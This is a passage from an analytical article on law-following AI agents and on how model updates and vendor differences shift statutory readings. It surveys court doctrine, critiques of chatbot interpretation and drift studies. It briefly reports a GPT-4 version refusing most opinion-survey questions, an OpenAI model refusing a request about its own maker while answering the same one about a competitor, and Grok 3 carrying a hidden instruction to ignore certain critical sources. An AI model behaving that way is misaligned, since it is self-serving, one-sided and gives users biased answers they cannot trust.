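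Judges also decide the question in front of them. Dalton's *Supreme Court overrules Aerotel and aligns UK approach to AI* reports that in February 2026 the UK Supreme Court abandoned a long-standing test for whether software inventions fall outside patent law and adopted the European Patent Office's interpretation. The judgment is dated and published, so patent lawyers know what changed and can argue about whether the change was wise. When version B replaced version A, nobody argued about how the law applies to cargo bicycles, and the new reading may have been only a side effect of training for something else.

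If asked, Version B could write a competent page on why the ordinance leaves out cargo bicycles, but that page would defend the answer without explaining why training had changed it. Maas and Olasunkanmi also doubt that anyone can rely on a model's written reasoning as a faithful account of how it reached its conclusion. Judges' reasons are incomplete too. O'Keefe and colleagues cite scholarship finding that judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. But unlike Version B's page, a judge's published reasons bind her court to some extent and give an appeal court something to reverse.

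A company could also deliberately change how its model reads the law. The workshop report treats the choice between a textualist and a purposivist agent as a design decision, and a company could announce that from next month its model will put more weight on a law's purpose. This would be more open, since someone would have considered the change and given reasons for it, but the company would still have no mandate to develop the meaning of a town's ordinance.

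The best defence of the update is that it is not meant to develop the law. A lawyer who changes her mind about cargo bicycles needs no mandate, because she changes only her advice. On this view the agent's reading is also advice, though the agent acts on it directly. This defence is right about the law, but it means the update cannot rely on the developmental doctrines, which justify changes by courts and other authorised bodies. Version B's reading must therefore be judged as an account of what the ordinance already requires, given what those bodies have decided. The comparison with a lawyer also understates the effect, since an update can change the conduct of every agent that runs on the model at once, whereas a lawyer who changes her mind changes the advice her own clients get, and other lawyers may still disagree.

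### Agencies that reverse their own readings

American federal agencies are a closer human parallel. They are not courts, they apply statutes on a large scale, and they sometimes change their reading of words that Congress has not changed. For forty years, the Supreme Court required judges to accept many of these new readings.

The rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution in areas with poor air. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency read this term to include a single piece of equipment. In 1981, under a new president, it allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could install a new boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Court set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether Congress directly answered the question.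 If it did, that answer is final. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judge must accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The Court did not hold the change of position against the agency, because it expected agencies to keep reconsidering their policies.

*National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005) extended the rule to statutes that a court had already interpreted. A federal appeals court had read the communications statute to treat cable broadband partly as a "telecommunications service", which carries heavier regulation. The Federal Communications Commission then classified it purely as an "information service" in 2002. The Supreme Court let the Commission's reading prevail because the earlier court had not held that its own reading was the only one the statute allowed. The Commission reversed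 itself in 2015, 2017 and 2024, each time interpreting the same definitions, which Congress had written in 1996.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". He rejected the idea that ambiguity by itself gives power to the agency. He wrote that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that judges have to find it. He also objected that *Chevron* let agencies change their interpretations repeatedly and left people in an "eternal fog of uncertainty". Justice Kagan argued in dissent that many ambiguities are questions of policy, and that Congress would rather leave them to experts who answer to an elected president than to judges.

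After the ruling, agencies can still interpret statutes and change their interpretations. Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, and judges may respect an agency's view, especially one adopted around the time of enactment and unchanged since. But an agency can no longer win a case simply because its reading is reasonable. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied the decision to broadband and struck down the Commission's latest reversal.

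The parallel with a model update holds up to a point, since in both cases a body other than a court changes its reading of the same words, and everyone who deals with that body is affected. Roberts's complaint about instability applies more strongly to providers, who replace models far more often than the Commission changed its reading. And if an agency that Congress chose to administer a statute gets no deference for its reading, a software company has a much weaker claim to any. Kagan's argument doesn't help the company either, because she relied on accountability as well as expertise, and a very good model might supply the expertise but not the accountability.

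The parallel fails in how the change happens. An agency that changes a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, take comments and answer the important ones. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), it must also acknowledge that it is changing position and give good reasons. People affected by the change can sue. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Labor Department had reversed a decades-old position on whether car dealers must pay overtime to employees who sell repair services. It gave almost no explanation, although dealers had set those employees' pay based on the old reading. Because of this, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the new reading and sent the case back to be decided without that deference.

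No courier or pedestrian could challenge version B in that way. Someone might sue the delivery company for riding through the park, and a court would then decide whether the ordinance covers cargo bicycles. But the court would be reviewing the company's conduct, and it would have no proposal, comments or statement of reasons to use in judging the change in interpretation that led the couriers to ride there.

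## The view that courts and officials, not the model, should settle the reading

Two lawyers may disagree about whether "vehicle" still means what it meant when the council passed the ordinance, yet both can accept that a court's ruling on cargo bicycles settles what couriers may do. The third view builds on that agreement and holds that a law-following agent should take its reading from the courts and officials whom the legal system empowers to decide, and should give no authority to the model's own sense of a word. Scholars have mostly debated the authority of a model's sense of words in cases where a judge asks a chatbot what a disputed phrase means, but many of their arguments also apply to agents.

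### Why critics would not ask the model

Much of the debate concerns two opinions by Judge Newsom. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an insurance claim depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a man who robbed a shop faced a longer sentence if pointing a gun at the cashier meant he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked chatbots about both terms and thought their answers useful.

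Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should not ask a chatbot directly what a legal term means. Newsom relied on the range of a model's training text, but Waldon and colleagues answer that the later training, on sample answers and people's ratings, uses much less ordinary language. In one public collection of ratings, a model offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung", and raters scored the answer three out of four for helpfulness. Training on such ratings steers a model towards answers that please people whose judgments about English may be poor. The examples come from only two public datasets, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it is.

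A model may also be unable to report what it has learned about a word. Waldon and colleagues cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy in which models generally gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, but their answers could contradict those probabilities when the researchers asked directly whether a sentence was good English. Similarly, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether a cargo bicycle is a vehicle, even if people in its training text rarely call it one.

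The direct question also does not always have one answer. A ban on "cars, bicycles, skateboards, wheelchairs, and other vehicles" arguably covers roller skates, though a plain ban on vehicles may not. If the park is the Retiro in Madrid, which has a large lake, "vehicles" plausibly includes canoes.

A judge who gets an answer from a model may have trouble defending it. When Waldon and colleagues put the trampoline question to a small open model, they reversed its answer by adding "If not, what would you call it?" If a company has changed its model since the judge used it, the losing party can't test the judge's version by repeating the question or trying a different one.

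Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, sort these problems into two gaps. The reliability gap is that small changes to the prompt or the settings can reverse an answer. The epistemic gap is that even a perfectly steady answer may measure the wrong thing. If a provider made every future version answer exactly as version A does, that would remove version drift, but it would not show that version A was right about cargo bicycles.

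Grimmelmann and colleagues also explain why a persuasive answer proves little. People value computer code for what it does, so how it was written hardly matters. But they accept a judicial opinion largely because a judge has worked from legal sources to a conclusion, and a model can now write a convincing opinion without that work. An agent that plans courier routes doesn't need a judge's legitimacy, because it isn't deciding anyone's case. But its fluent explanation of a route can still mislead its principal, because it can write one without working through the law.

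A model's answer can also reflect what its provider wants. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, describe how companies shape answers through the principles they train on, instructions users don't see, and filters that block some replies. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company's head of engineering said an employee had added it without asking and that the company had since removed it. Curl and colleagues also asked an OpenAI model for existing laws that could inspire a law aimed narrowly at companies like OpenAI. It refused, but answered the same question about Anthropic, a competitor.

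People who hold this view fear that a company could train a model to read statutes and contracts in its own favour, and that outsiders would struggle to prove it. Their examples show how easily one employee can change the instructions behind everyone's answers, though none involves a company distorting the reading of a statute. A provider whose customers complain about refusals also has an ordinary commercial reason to prefer permissive readings.

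Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, assume for the sake of argument that a model could accurately predict what ordinary people think a law means. They still object, because they think applying a legal term requires a value judgment. Whether a ban on vehicles covers a baby stroller may depend on what harm the ban is meant to prevent, and they think a prediction of popular opinion has no democratic authority to decide that.

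### The reply that a model is one aid among several

Newsom claims less for chatbots than this criticism might suggest. He calls a model "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit", to use alongside dictionaries and other aids, and he wants judges who consult a model to publish their questions and the full answers. The older aids have faults too. Pruss and Allen accuse a Florida judge of cherry-picking between two dictionary senses of "sanitation" in a 2022 case, in which she struck down the federal requirement to wear masks on public transport.

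Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman defend the use of models for contracts. Grimmelman and colleagues report that the two think the method is already good enough for many cases where courts now use more expensive methods. Judges are divided. In *Ross v. United States*, as Curl and colleagues describe it, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals refused to treat ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge. One judge wrote separately to express optimism about models in the courts, and a dissenting judge used ChatGPT's answers to support his position.

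The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Curl and colleagues would let judges use models to gather historical sources. Waldon and colleagues recommend asking a model for the strongest arguments on each side of a dispute. When they did this for "physically restrained", the answers led them to an ambiguity. "Physically" can describe either how someone restrains a person or what kind of freedom the person loses. The model also invented a dictionary definition, so someone has to check what it produces. Waldon and colleagues compare this use to a judge's conversations with a law clerk. A judge can take ideas from a clerk, but can't justify a ruling by saying that the clerk thought so. Curl and colleagues resist this comparison because judges choose their clerks, whereas a company controls the model and can change it at any time.

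They still disagree about whether a model's answer counts as evidence of meaning. But even Newsom's position gives little support to an agent that relies on its own reading. In *Snell* he wrote that a model's best use is to help discern how people use a word, as a dictionary does, and not to apply the word to particular facts. The delivery agent has to apply "vehicle" to a particular bicycle, and no judge reviews its reading before the courier sets off.

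### Predicting what a court would decide

The agent therefore needs a better standard than its feel for the language. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two in the research agenda at the end of their article. One is the agent's own considered judgment, reached by reasoning from the legal materials much as a lawyer does. They worry that this could lead an agent to radically unorthodox conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. The agent might also find no answer in the law. And people need some way to tell whether it is reading the law in good faith or only rationalising what it wants to do.

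The alternative is for the agent to follow its prediction of what a court would decide. This ties the reading to a human institution that already has the authority to settle disputes. In *Deleon*, Newsom and another judge thought that the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" required something like holding or tying. But the court had already held in earlier cases that pointing a gun could be enough, and it followed those rulings. An agent that relied only on the ordinary meaning would have got that court's law wrong.

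Federal courts already make such predictions. When a case depends on state law and the state's own decisions don't settle the point, federal judges estimate how the state's highest court would rule. Lawyers call this an *Erie* guess, after a 1938 Supreme Court case. A judge making one may not base it on the fact that a member of the state court takes bribes. O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly bar the agent from counting on bribing or intimidating anyone, hiding evidence, lying under oath or obtaining a presidential pardon. Any of these might change the result of a case, but they have no bearing on whether the conduct is legal.

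For the same reason, the agent should disregard the chance that a violation will go unnoticed. The delivery company may be sure that nobody will sue over a park path. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast their agent with the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. The bad man cares about the law only as a forecast of what the state will do to him, and an AI henchman has the same attitude. To avoid it, the agent has to predict how a court would rule if the case came before it with all the facts, however unlikely anyone is to bring the case.

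Even that hypothetical question is hard to answer for some rules. Many rules that bind the executive branch of the US government are unlikely ever to reach a court in a form it can decide, which leaves the agent little basis for a prediction. Officials might settle the reading instead. The president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this power, ultimately to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government to use AI agents that would sometimes refuse to follow the president's interpretation. An agent that always accepts the president's reading offers little protection against a president who wants to break the law, which is one of the main dangers behind their proposal, but an agent that rejects it puts a model's reading above an elected official's.

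### Whether prediction stops version drift

Suppose the delivery agent follows predicted rulings instead of its own sense of "vehicle". If the state's highest court has held that electric cargo bicycles are vehicles under ordinances like this one, versions A and B should both keep the couriers out of the park, even if they understand the word differently, because the ruling governs the company's conduct whichever model it uses. Much of the drift would disappear, though versions may still differ in whether they find the ruling and recognise that it applies. For example, a court that ruled on two-wheeled bicycles may not have had three-wheeled ones in mind.

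Version drift returns when the legal question is open. If no court has considered cargo bicycles, the agent's prediction of a ruling is another output of the same model and depends on the same training and prompt. Version A might put the chance that a court would call the bicycle a vehicle at 55 per cent and version B at 45 per cent, so switching versions would change the couriers' route as before.

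Predicting how courts will rule may even add causes of drift. The agent has to work out which court to predict. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether pointing a gun physically restrains the victim, so an agent could give opposite answers in Georgia and Illinois and be right in both. It also has to guess how the judges reason. If a judge who gives great weight to a law's purpose retires, the agent may change its prediction even though no court has issued a new decision.

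But a prediction about a court is easier to check than a claim about ordinary meaning, because courts sometimes answer the question. Nobody can survey the townspeople of 1960, but if a court rules on cargo bicycles next year, the company can see which version predicted the ruling. This narrows the epistemic gap, though rulings on any one word are rare, and the disputes people litigate are not a representative sample of the questions an agent meets.

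Agents could make such rulings even rarer. O'Keefe and colleagues note that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. If every delivery agent avoids the park because a court would probably rule against deliveries there, no courier gets a ticket to challenge, and the court never has the chance to rule the other way.

An agent that follows courts and officials must also change its reading when a court or an authorised official settles the question differently. Waldon and colleagues report that the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines at issue in *Deleon*, proposed in April 2025 to limit the longer sentence to cases of physical contact or confinement, such as tying someone up. Once such an amendment takes effect, an agent that advises on sentences in Georgia should reverse its reading, and it would be wrong to keep the old one for the sake of consistency. On this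 view, the release of a new model is not by itself a reason for the agent to change its reading.

### When the agent should ask a lawyer

For questions that no court or official has settled, O'Keefe and colleagues expect that agents will be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. The cargo bicycle question is a good one to refer because the agent's conduct depends entirely on the answer. It comes up on 200 trips a day, so one consultation would serve for thousands of trips. The agent can also wait safely, because the route around the park is legal on either reading and adds only eight minutes. Referral matters more when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and most when neither choice is safe, as in a hospital where a wrong reading could either break the law or deny a patient lawful treatment.

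If the model alone decides which questions are doubtful enough to refer to the lawyer, an update can change which ones it refers, and its confident mistakes will never be referred. A modern reader may feel no doubt about the phrase "contracts of employment" in the 1925 arbitration statute, and a model could answer just as firmly. The decision to refer should therefore not rest only on how sure the model seems. The agent could refer any question if its answer changes when the question is slightly reworded, or if its answer has changed since the last update. The principal's lawyers could also list in advance the terms that must always go to them.

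A lawyer's answer isn't the law either. Two lawyers could disagree about the bicycle, and the company's own lawyer has some reason to conclude that the path is open. But a written opinion is signed and dated, and it doesn't change when the provider releases version C. The agent can help by sending the lawyer the best arguments on both sides, as Waldon and colleagues recommend for judges, instead of a single answer to approve.

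### One ruling that redirects every agent

A court ruling could affect agents much more than it affects people. O'Keefe and colleagues ask readers to imagine that a single federal trial judge could change every law-following agent's reading at once. Among people, such a ruling binds the parties, and other trial judges remain free to disagree. Lawyers elsewhere may discount it if they think the judge has odd views, and will give their clients varied advice. Agents that run on the same model would probably all respond in much the same way. Where the prediction stood at 55 to 45, one new ruling could reverse it, and couriers in many towns would change their route overnight.

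O'Keefe and colleagues fear that this would multiply the harm of a mistaken ruling and spread one judge's idiosyncratic philosophy, even if every judge acts in good faith. It would also increase the pressure on judges to use their power over what agents do. As a possible remedy, they suggest that a panel of federal trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, first hear any dispute about the law governing such agents. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because they need an unusual degree of public acceptance.

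Random selection would make it harder to shop for a sympathetic judge, and several judges are less likely than one to share an eccentric view. But a panel's ruling could still redirect every agent at once. The scheme would also suit the park ordinance badly, because the state's courts have the last word on local law and federal judges from around the country would have to make an *Erie* guess about it.

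As a simpler safeguard, the prediction standard could require an agent to give each ruling only the force it has in law. A trial judge's decision in Ohio would bind the parties, carry some weight elsewhere in Ohio, and be only weak evidence of how a court in Oregon would read a differently worded ordinance. This would slow the spread of a bad ruling if the model weighs precedents well, but that ability may vary between versions.

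## How far readings differ between model versions and between vendors

Versions A and B of the courier agent's model are hypothetical. Researchers have studied how often real updates change a model's answers, but mostly on tasks outside the law. Their results still give some idea of how large the changes can be, and of how easy it is to mistake ordinary randomness for a change.

### Two versions of ChatGPT's models in 2023

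Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The questions covered mathematics, opinion surveys, code, a US medical licensing exam and other subjects, but included no legal task. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the researchers' method of comparing versions is still useful.

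In their test on prime numbers, GPT-4 told prime from composite correctly 84.0 per cent of the time in March and 51.1 per cent in June. The June version had stopped writing out its steps and called almost all of the 1,000 test numbers composite, though half were prime, so the drop reflected a new default answer rather than a collapse in arithmetic. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. A law-following agent could change in the same way. If a new version answered "not a violation" to every doubtful question, it would score 50 per cent on a test of such questions in which half the items were violations. The company might then look for dozens of changed readings when a single changed default explained them all.

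The medical exam is closer to legal work, since it tests professional knowledge. GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, yet 12.2 per cent of its answers differed between the two versions. GPT-3.5's score fell by less than one point, while 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. The updates corrected some mistakes and introduced others. These changes largely cancelled out in the overall score, so a steady score does not mean that any particular answer stayed the same.

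The opinion survey had 1,506 questions with no right answers, so it is a little like a dispute over a vague word. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of them in March but only 22.1 per cent in June, because it had begun refusing to answer. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but its June version gave a different opinion from its March version on 27 per cent of the questions. When Chen and colleagues ran the survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, the March version changed its answer on 2.8 per cent of questions and the June version on 7.0 per cent, so chance explains only a small part of the 27 per cent difference.

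### Why a model's disagreement with itself comes off first

Suppose version A calls the cargo bicycle a vehicle with probability *a*, and version B does so with probability *b*. One answer from each version will differ with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Two answers from version A will also differ from each other with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and two answers from version B with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Subtracting the average of these two self-disagreement rates from the first probability leaves (*a* − *b*)². This is zero when both versions are equally likely to call the bicycle a vehicle, however random their answers are, and one when they always give opposite answers.

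With the invented figures of 55 and 45 per cent, single answers from the two versions differ 50.5 per cent of the time. Two answers from the same version differ 49.5 per cent of the time, so the update adds only one percentage point of disagreement. Even so, every courier changes route after the update if the agent always acts on the more probable answer. If the agent instead draws a fresh answer for each trip, the share of couriers who ride through the park rises from 45 to 55 per cent.

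For GPT-3.5's opinions, subtracting the average of 2.8 and 7.0 from 27 in the same way leaves a large change of about 22 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes those reruns as the closest published counterpart of its own "null test", which measures how much answers vary when nothing has changed. It also criticizes every earlier drift study it lists for not stating how small a change the study could have detected.

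In law the baseline can be much higher. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals decided by two-to-one votes. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarize each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments, with the names changed. Then they asked late 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win. They asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, at the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable.

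Across repeated runs, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. In a smaller trial, o1 did so on 14 of 50 questions, but its maker did not allow the more repeatable setting. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. This makes drift hard to detect by reading explanations, because a competent argument for the new answer might also have come from the old version on another run.

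These percentages overstate the amount to subtract, because a question counted as unstable whether its 20 answers split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. With a 19 to 1 split, two fresh answers would differ about 10 per cent of the time, and with a 14 to 6 split about 42 per cent. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers, so two runs would have agreed far more often than the percentages suggest. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also chose their questions because judges had disagreed about them, and an agent's daily work should contain fewer such questions.

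Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found much steadier answers on a more routine task. GPT-4o-mini read US consumers' complaints about financial companies and chose between no remedy, a non-monetary one and money. To check for drift, Priest gave the model identical texts of complaints it had decided on 19 October, and it made the same choice in 97.2 per cent of cases. With the three options scored 0, 1 and 2, the average difference was 0.000 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.005 to 0.005), which rules out all but a tiny shift in the average. A second system, which gives a probability for each remedy, differed from its earlier scores by no more than it did when it scored the same text twice.

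Priest's check compared a model with itself after a short interval, so it gives little evidence about what happens when a provider releases a successor. An average of zero could also hide changes in opposite directions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one measured component of a model's bias halved between June and August while a closely related one stayed exactly the same.

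### Legal tasks put to successive versions

No study has turned up that tracks how several generations of leading models read one statutory term, such as "vehicle" or "employee". Such a study would provide the most direct evidence. Existing work addresses the question indirectly, in different ways.

The study closest to this question is *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), which tested models on rules with nested exceptions, such as "this is required unless that applies, unless something else overrides it". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented statute on certifying spacecraft. When asked each of the seven failed questions ten more times, it was wrong every time, so chance is a very poor explanation for the errors. In a repeat test in April, under the same model name, the error rate had fallen from about 10 per cent to 1.5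 per cent, or one question in 68. On an invented insurance policy for construction work, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 96.6 to 100 per cent with the same prompt.

Neither provider had announced a new version, so these were silent changes in behaviour under the same model name. They were also improvements. Every mistake that Simpson and colleagues observed in March was a wrongful denial, such as the rejection of an eligible applicant. A law-following agent that made such mistakes would have been too strict in March and become more permissive by April, correctly but without explanation.

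The evidence has limits. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine as the remedy for this instability. They withdrew an earlier finding about how much reasoning effort helps on the construction policy after failing to reproduce it. Questions about nested exceptions also test logic more than the meaning of words. Each question had a definite answer, whereas the text of the park ordinance does not settle whether a cargo bicycle is a vehicle.

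Their results also show that a new prompt can affect readings more than a silent change. Wrongful denials on the spacecraft statute fell from seven to four when they rewrote the instructions to warn Claude Opus 4.6 about its typical mistake, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared, and accuracy dropped from 90 to 65 per cent.

Experiments in judging offer limited evidence on how readings differ between models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy, which had swayed the human judges at the margins, did not. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner sums up the result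 as "The AI was a formalist", and the article says that further experiments showed the same pattern, including one on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. These results suggest that the tendency persists across tasks, but showing the effect of a change of model would require giving the same case file to a newer version.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented legal citations did not consistently decline. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Inventing a case is a different error from misreading a word, but it matters for an agent that bases its readings on court rulings, because the agent has to find real ones. The finding is also a reason not to assume that a newer version is better at legal work.

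The largest recent gap between versions comes from academic peer review. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares how Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor Opus 5.5 rated the same submissions. When both models were told that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted and asked to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 would have accepted 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 only 12 per cent. The gap was 74 percentage points when the researchers changed the rating instructions and 43 when they changed the software around the model. Google's Gemini models showed a gap of 63 points between versions under the changed rating instructions.

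The Claude figures come from only 24 papers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is clear. Nineteen papers went from acceptance to rejection under the 30 per cent instruction, and none went the other way. Random variation would have moved some papers in each direction, so this pattern suggests that the model's standard shifted.

Accepting a paper and applying a statute both involve using a loose standard to reach a yes-or-no result, so a new version of an agent's model might likewise read "vehicle" or "reasonable care" more strictly or more loosely. A statute gives the model more to go on than a request to rate quality, so versions may well differ less on legal terms. Still, the prompt did not bring either version near 30 per cent, which is discouraging for a company that hopes to fix drift by telling the agent how strict to be.

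Some comparisons find little change between versions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers on 18 biases in managers' decisions. The amount of drift evidently depends on the task, so it is risky to apply any of these figures to how a model reads a statute.

### What further training does to a reading

The insurance experiment by Purushothama and colleagues, which they revised in May 2026, isolates one cause of different readings: instruction tuning, which is further training on sample requests and replies. Developers of several open models release versions from before and after this tuning. Comparing the two is a kind of controlled update, because the model and its original training text stay the same while the later training differs.

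Each of the 138 scenarios depends on the meaning of a term in an insurance policy. In one, the policy covers car accessories, and a car accident damages a GPS navigation system. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the US had already judged the scenarios, with about 30 judgments on each, and the majority found the loss covered in 84. The table shows how many times each model answered "covered" when asked the plainest form of the question. The last column gives the fewest answers that could have changed to produce the new total. The true number may be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

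| Model | "Covered" before tuning | "Covered" after tuning | Answers changed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 138 | 138 | 0 |
| Llama-3B | 127 | 53 | 74 |
| Llama-8B | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Llama-70B | 28 | 59 | 31 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70 | 53 | 17 |
| Gemma-7B | 39 | 131 | 92 |

Tuning made Llama-8B deny every claim and Gemma-7B grant nearly all of them. A user who knew only that a developer had given a model more training of this general kind could not have guessed which way its readings would move, or how far. (Llama-70B is a less clean comparison than the rest, because its tuned form came from a later release.)

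Before tuning, Llama-8B answered "covered" in 80 scenarios, very close to the human majority's 84, but the two sets of scenarios differed. Purushothama and colleagues measured how well each model's probabilities tracked the share of people who answered "covered". With the best of their nine wordings, Llama-8B's probabilities accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in human opinion before tuning and 20 per cent after it. The tuned model therefore tracked human opinion slightly better, even though it answered "not covered" every time. Tuning appears to have shifted the threshold for a "yes" well above the model's probabilities for all 138 scenarios. A tester who looked only at the yes-or-no answers would see all 80 "covered" answers disappear and might conclude that the model no longer understood insurance terms.

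These figures suggest what further training can do, but they don't predict how the next release of a leading model will behave. Most of the models are small, all of them are old, and turning a model trained on raw text into a tuned assistant is probably a much larger change than a routine update. Insurance terms are also contract language, and courts do not always read contracts the way they read statutes. GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiment, answered "covered" 77 times and accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in human opinion at its best wording. With an ideal cut-off, it matched the human majority in 83 per cent of scenarios, while always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 per cent.

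Purushothama and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Petersen and others, who collected new human judgments on similar scenarios and tested GPT-5. GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording with its reasoning mode on, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Newer models may therefore be less sensitive to wording without being much closer to ordinary meaning. For the delivery company, a steadier model would make drift easier to measure, because wording would account for less of the difference between versions.

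### How vendors compare

In 2024, Judge Newsom asked three vendors' chatbots what "physically restrained" means and got 30 answers, which differed in length and examples but agreed in substance. The variation "initially spooked" him, he wrote in an opinion that Techdirt quotes at length, but he came to see it as a point in the models' favour. He reasoned that people asked the same question on the street wouldn't answer in identical words either, and that the "common core" of their answers would be the phrase's ordinary meaning.

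The 30 answers are good evidence that the three vendors' models defined the phrase similarly that year. They are weaker evidence that the models would apply it similarly, since Newsom asked for a definition, not a decision about a robber with a gun. Ten answers from each model could also miss a rare difference. If a model gave a different core meaning one time in twenty, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none of its ten answers included it.

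Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models to decide which party should win court cases, based on summaries. The models chose the same party 79 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, 72 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and 70 per cent for Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Random guesses would match half the time. The models' choices matched the courts' decisions only 46 to 54 per cent of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may have agreed with each other because the summaries favoured one side in some questions, or because similar training leads to similar answers.

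The published totals don't show exactly how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of vendor and how much from noise, but they do set a minimum for the vendor's share. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 disagreed 30 per cent of the time. Noise would be greatest if every unstable question were an even coin toss, in which case two runs of Claude would differ on about 5 per cent of all questions and two runs of Gemini on about 25 per cent. The average of those is 15, so at least half of the 30 points must reflect a real difference between the models. The same calculation for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 leaves at least 7 points out of 21. The true vendor effect was probably larger, since many of the unstable questions were far from an even split.

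The models in that test are about two years old. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested current models, though not on law. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations, from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, to score from −5 to +5 the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents. He ran the questions twice a day so that he could separate noise within a day from change over time and from differences between models.

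Two runs of Claude or Gemini on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Runs 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, and different models on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88. For most of these chatbots, switching models changed a judgment more than waiting 25 days did. The exception was two settings of Claude Opus 5, which differed from each other only as much as two runs of the same setting did. Part of the apparent change over time was not drift, because Vasilyev shuffled the order of the questions each day, and the scores jumped from one day to the next by more than a day's news could plausibly explain.

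A law-following agent usually has to decide only which side of a line a case falls on. By that measure, the vendors look much closer together. Two different models gave the same action opposite signs in only 4.3 per cent of comparisons, and Gemini's own scores for an action differed in sign nearly as often on the same day. Vendors might still disagree about cargo bicycles. Many of the presidential actions scored well away from zero, whereas a borderline legal term is more like an action near zero, where a small difference in degree is enough to reverse the answer.

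Vasilyev also found three changes during the month that shifted the judgments but were barely visible or invisible in the chat interface. For instance, on several days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Someone comparing two vendors on a single afternoon could have mistaken a temporary change like this for a lasting difference between them.

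Legal grading offers some evidence that models from different vendors converge. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 models marked essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Human examiners had split into a majority and a minority reading on points the marking rules did not cover. Twenty-two models took the majority's side, three fell between the two, and one came close to the minority reading but did not consistently reach it. The pattern held across vendors, sizes and prices. On 15 items that several examiners had marked, three leading models also agreed with one another more than the examiners did (0.77 versus 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement).

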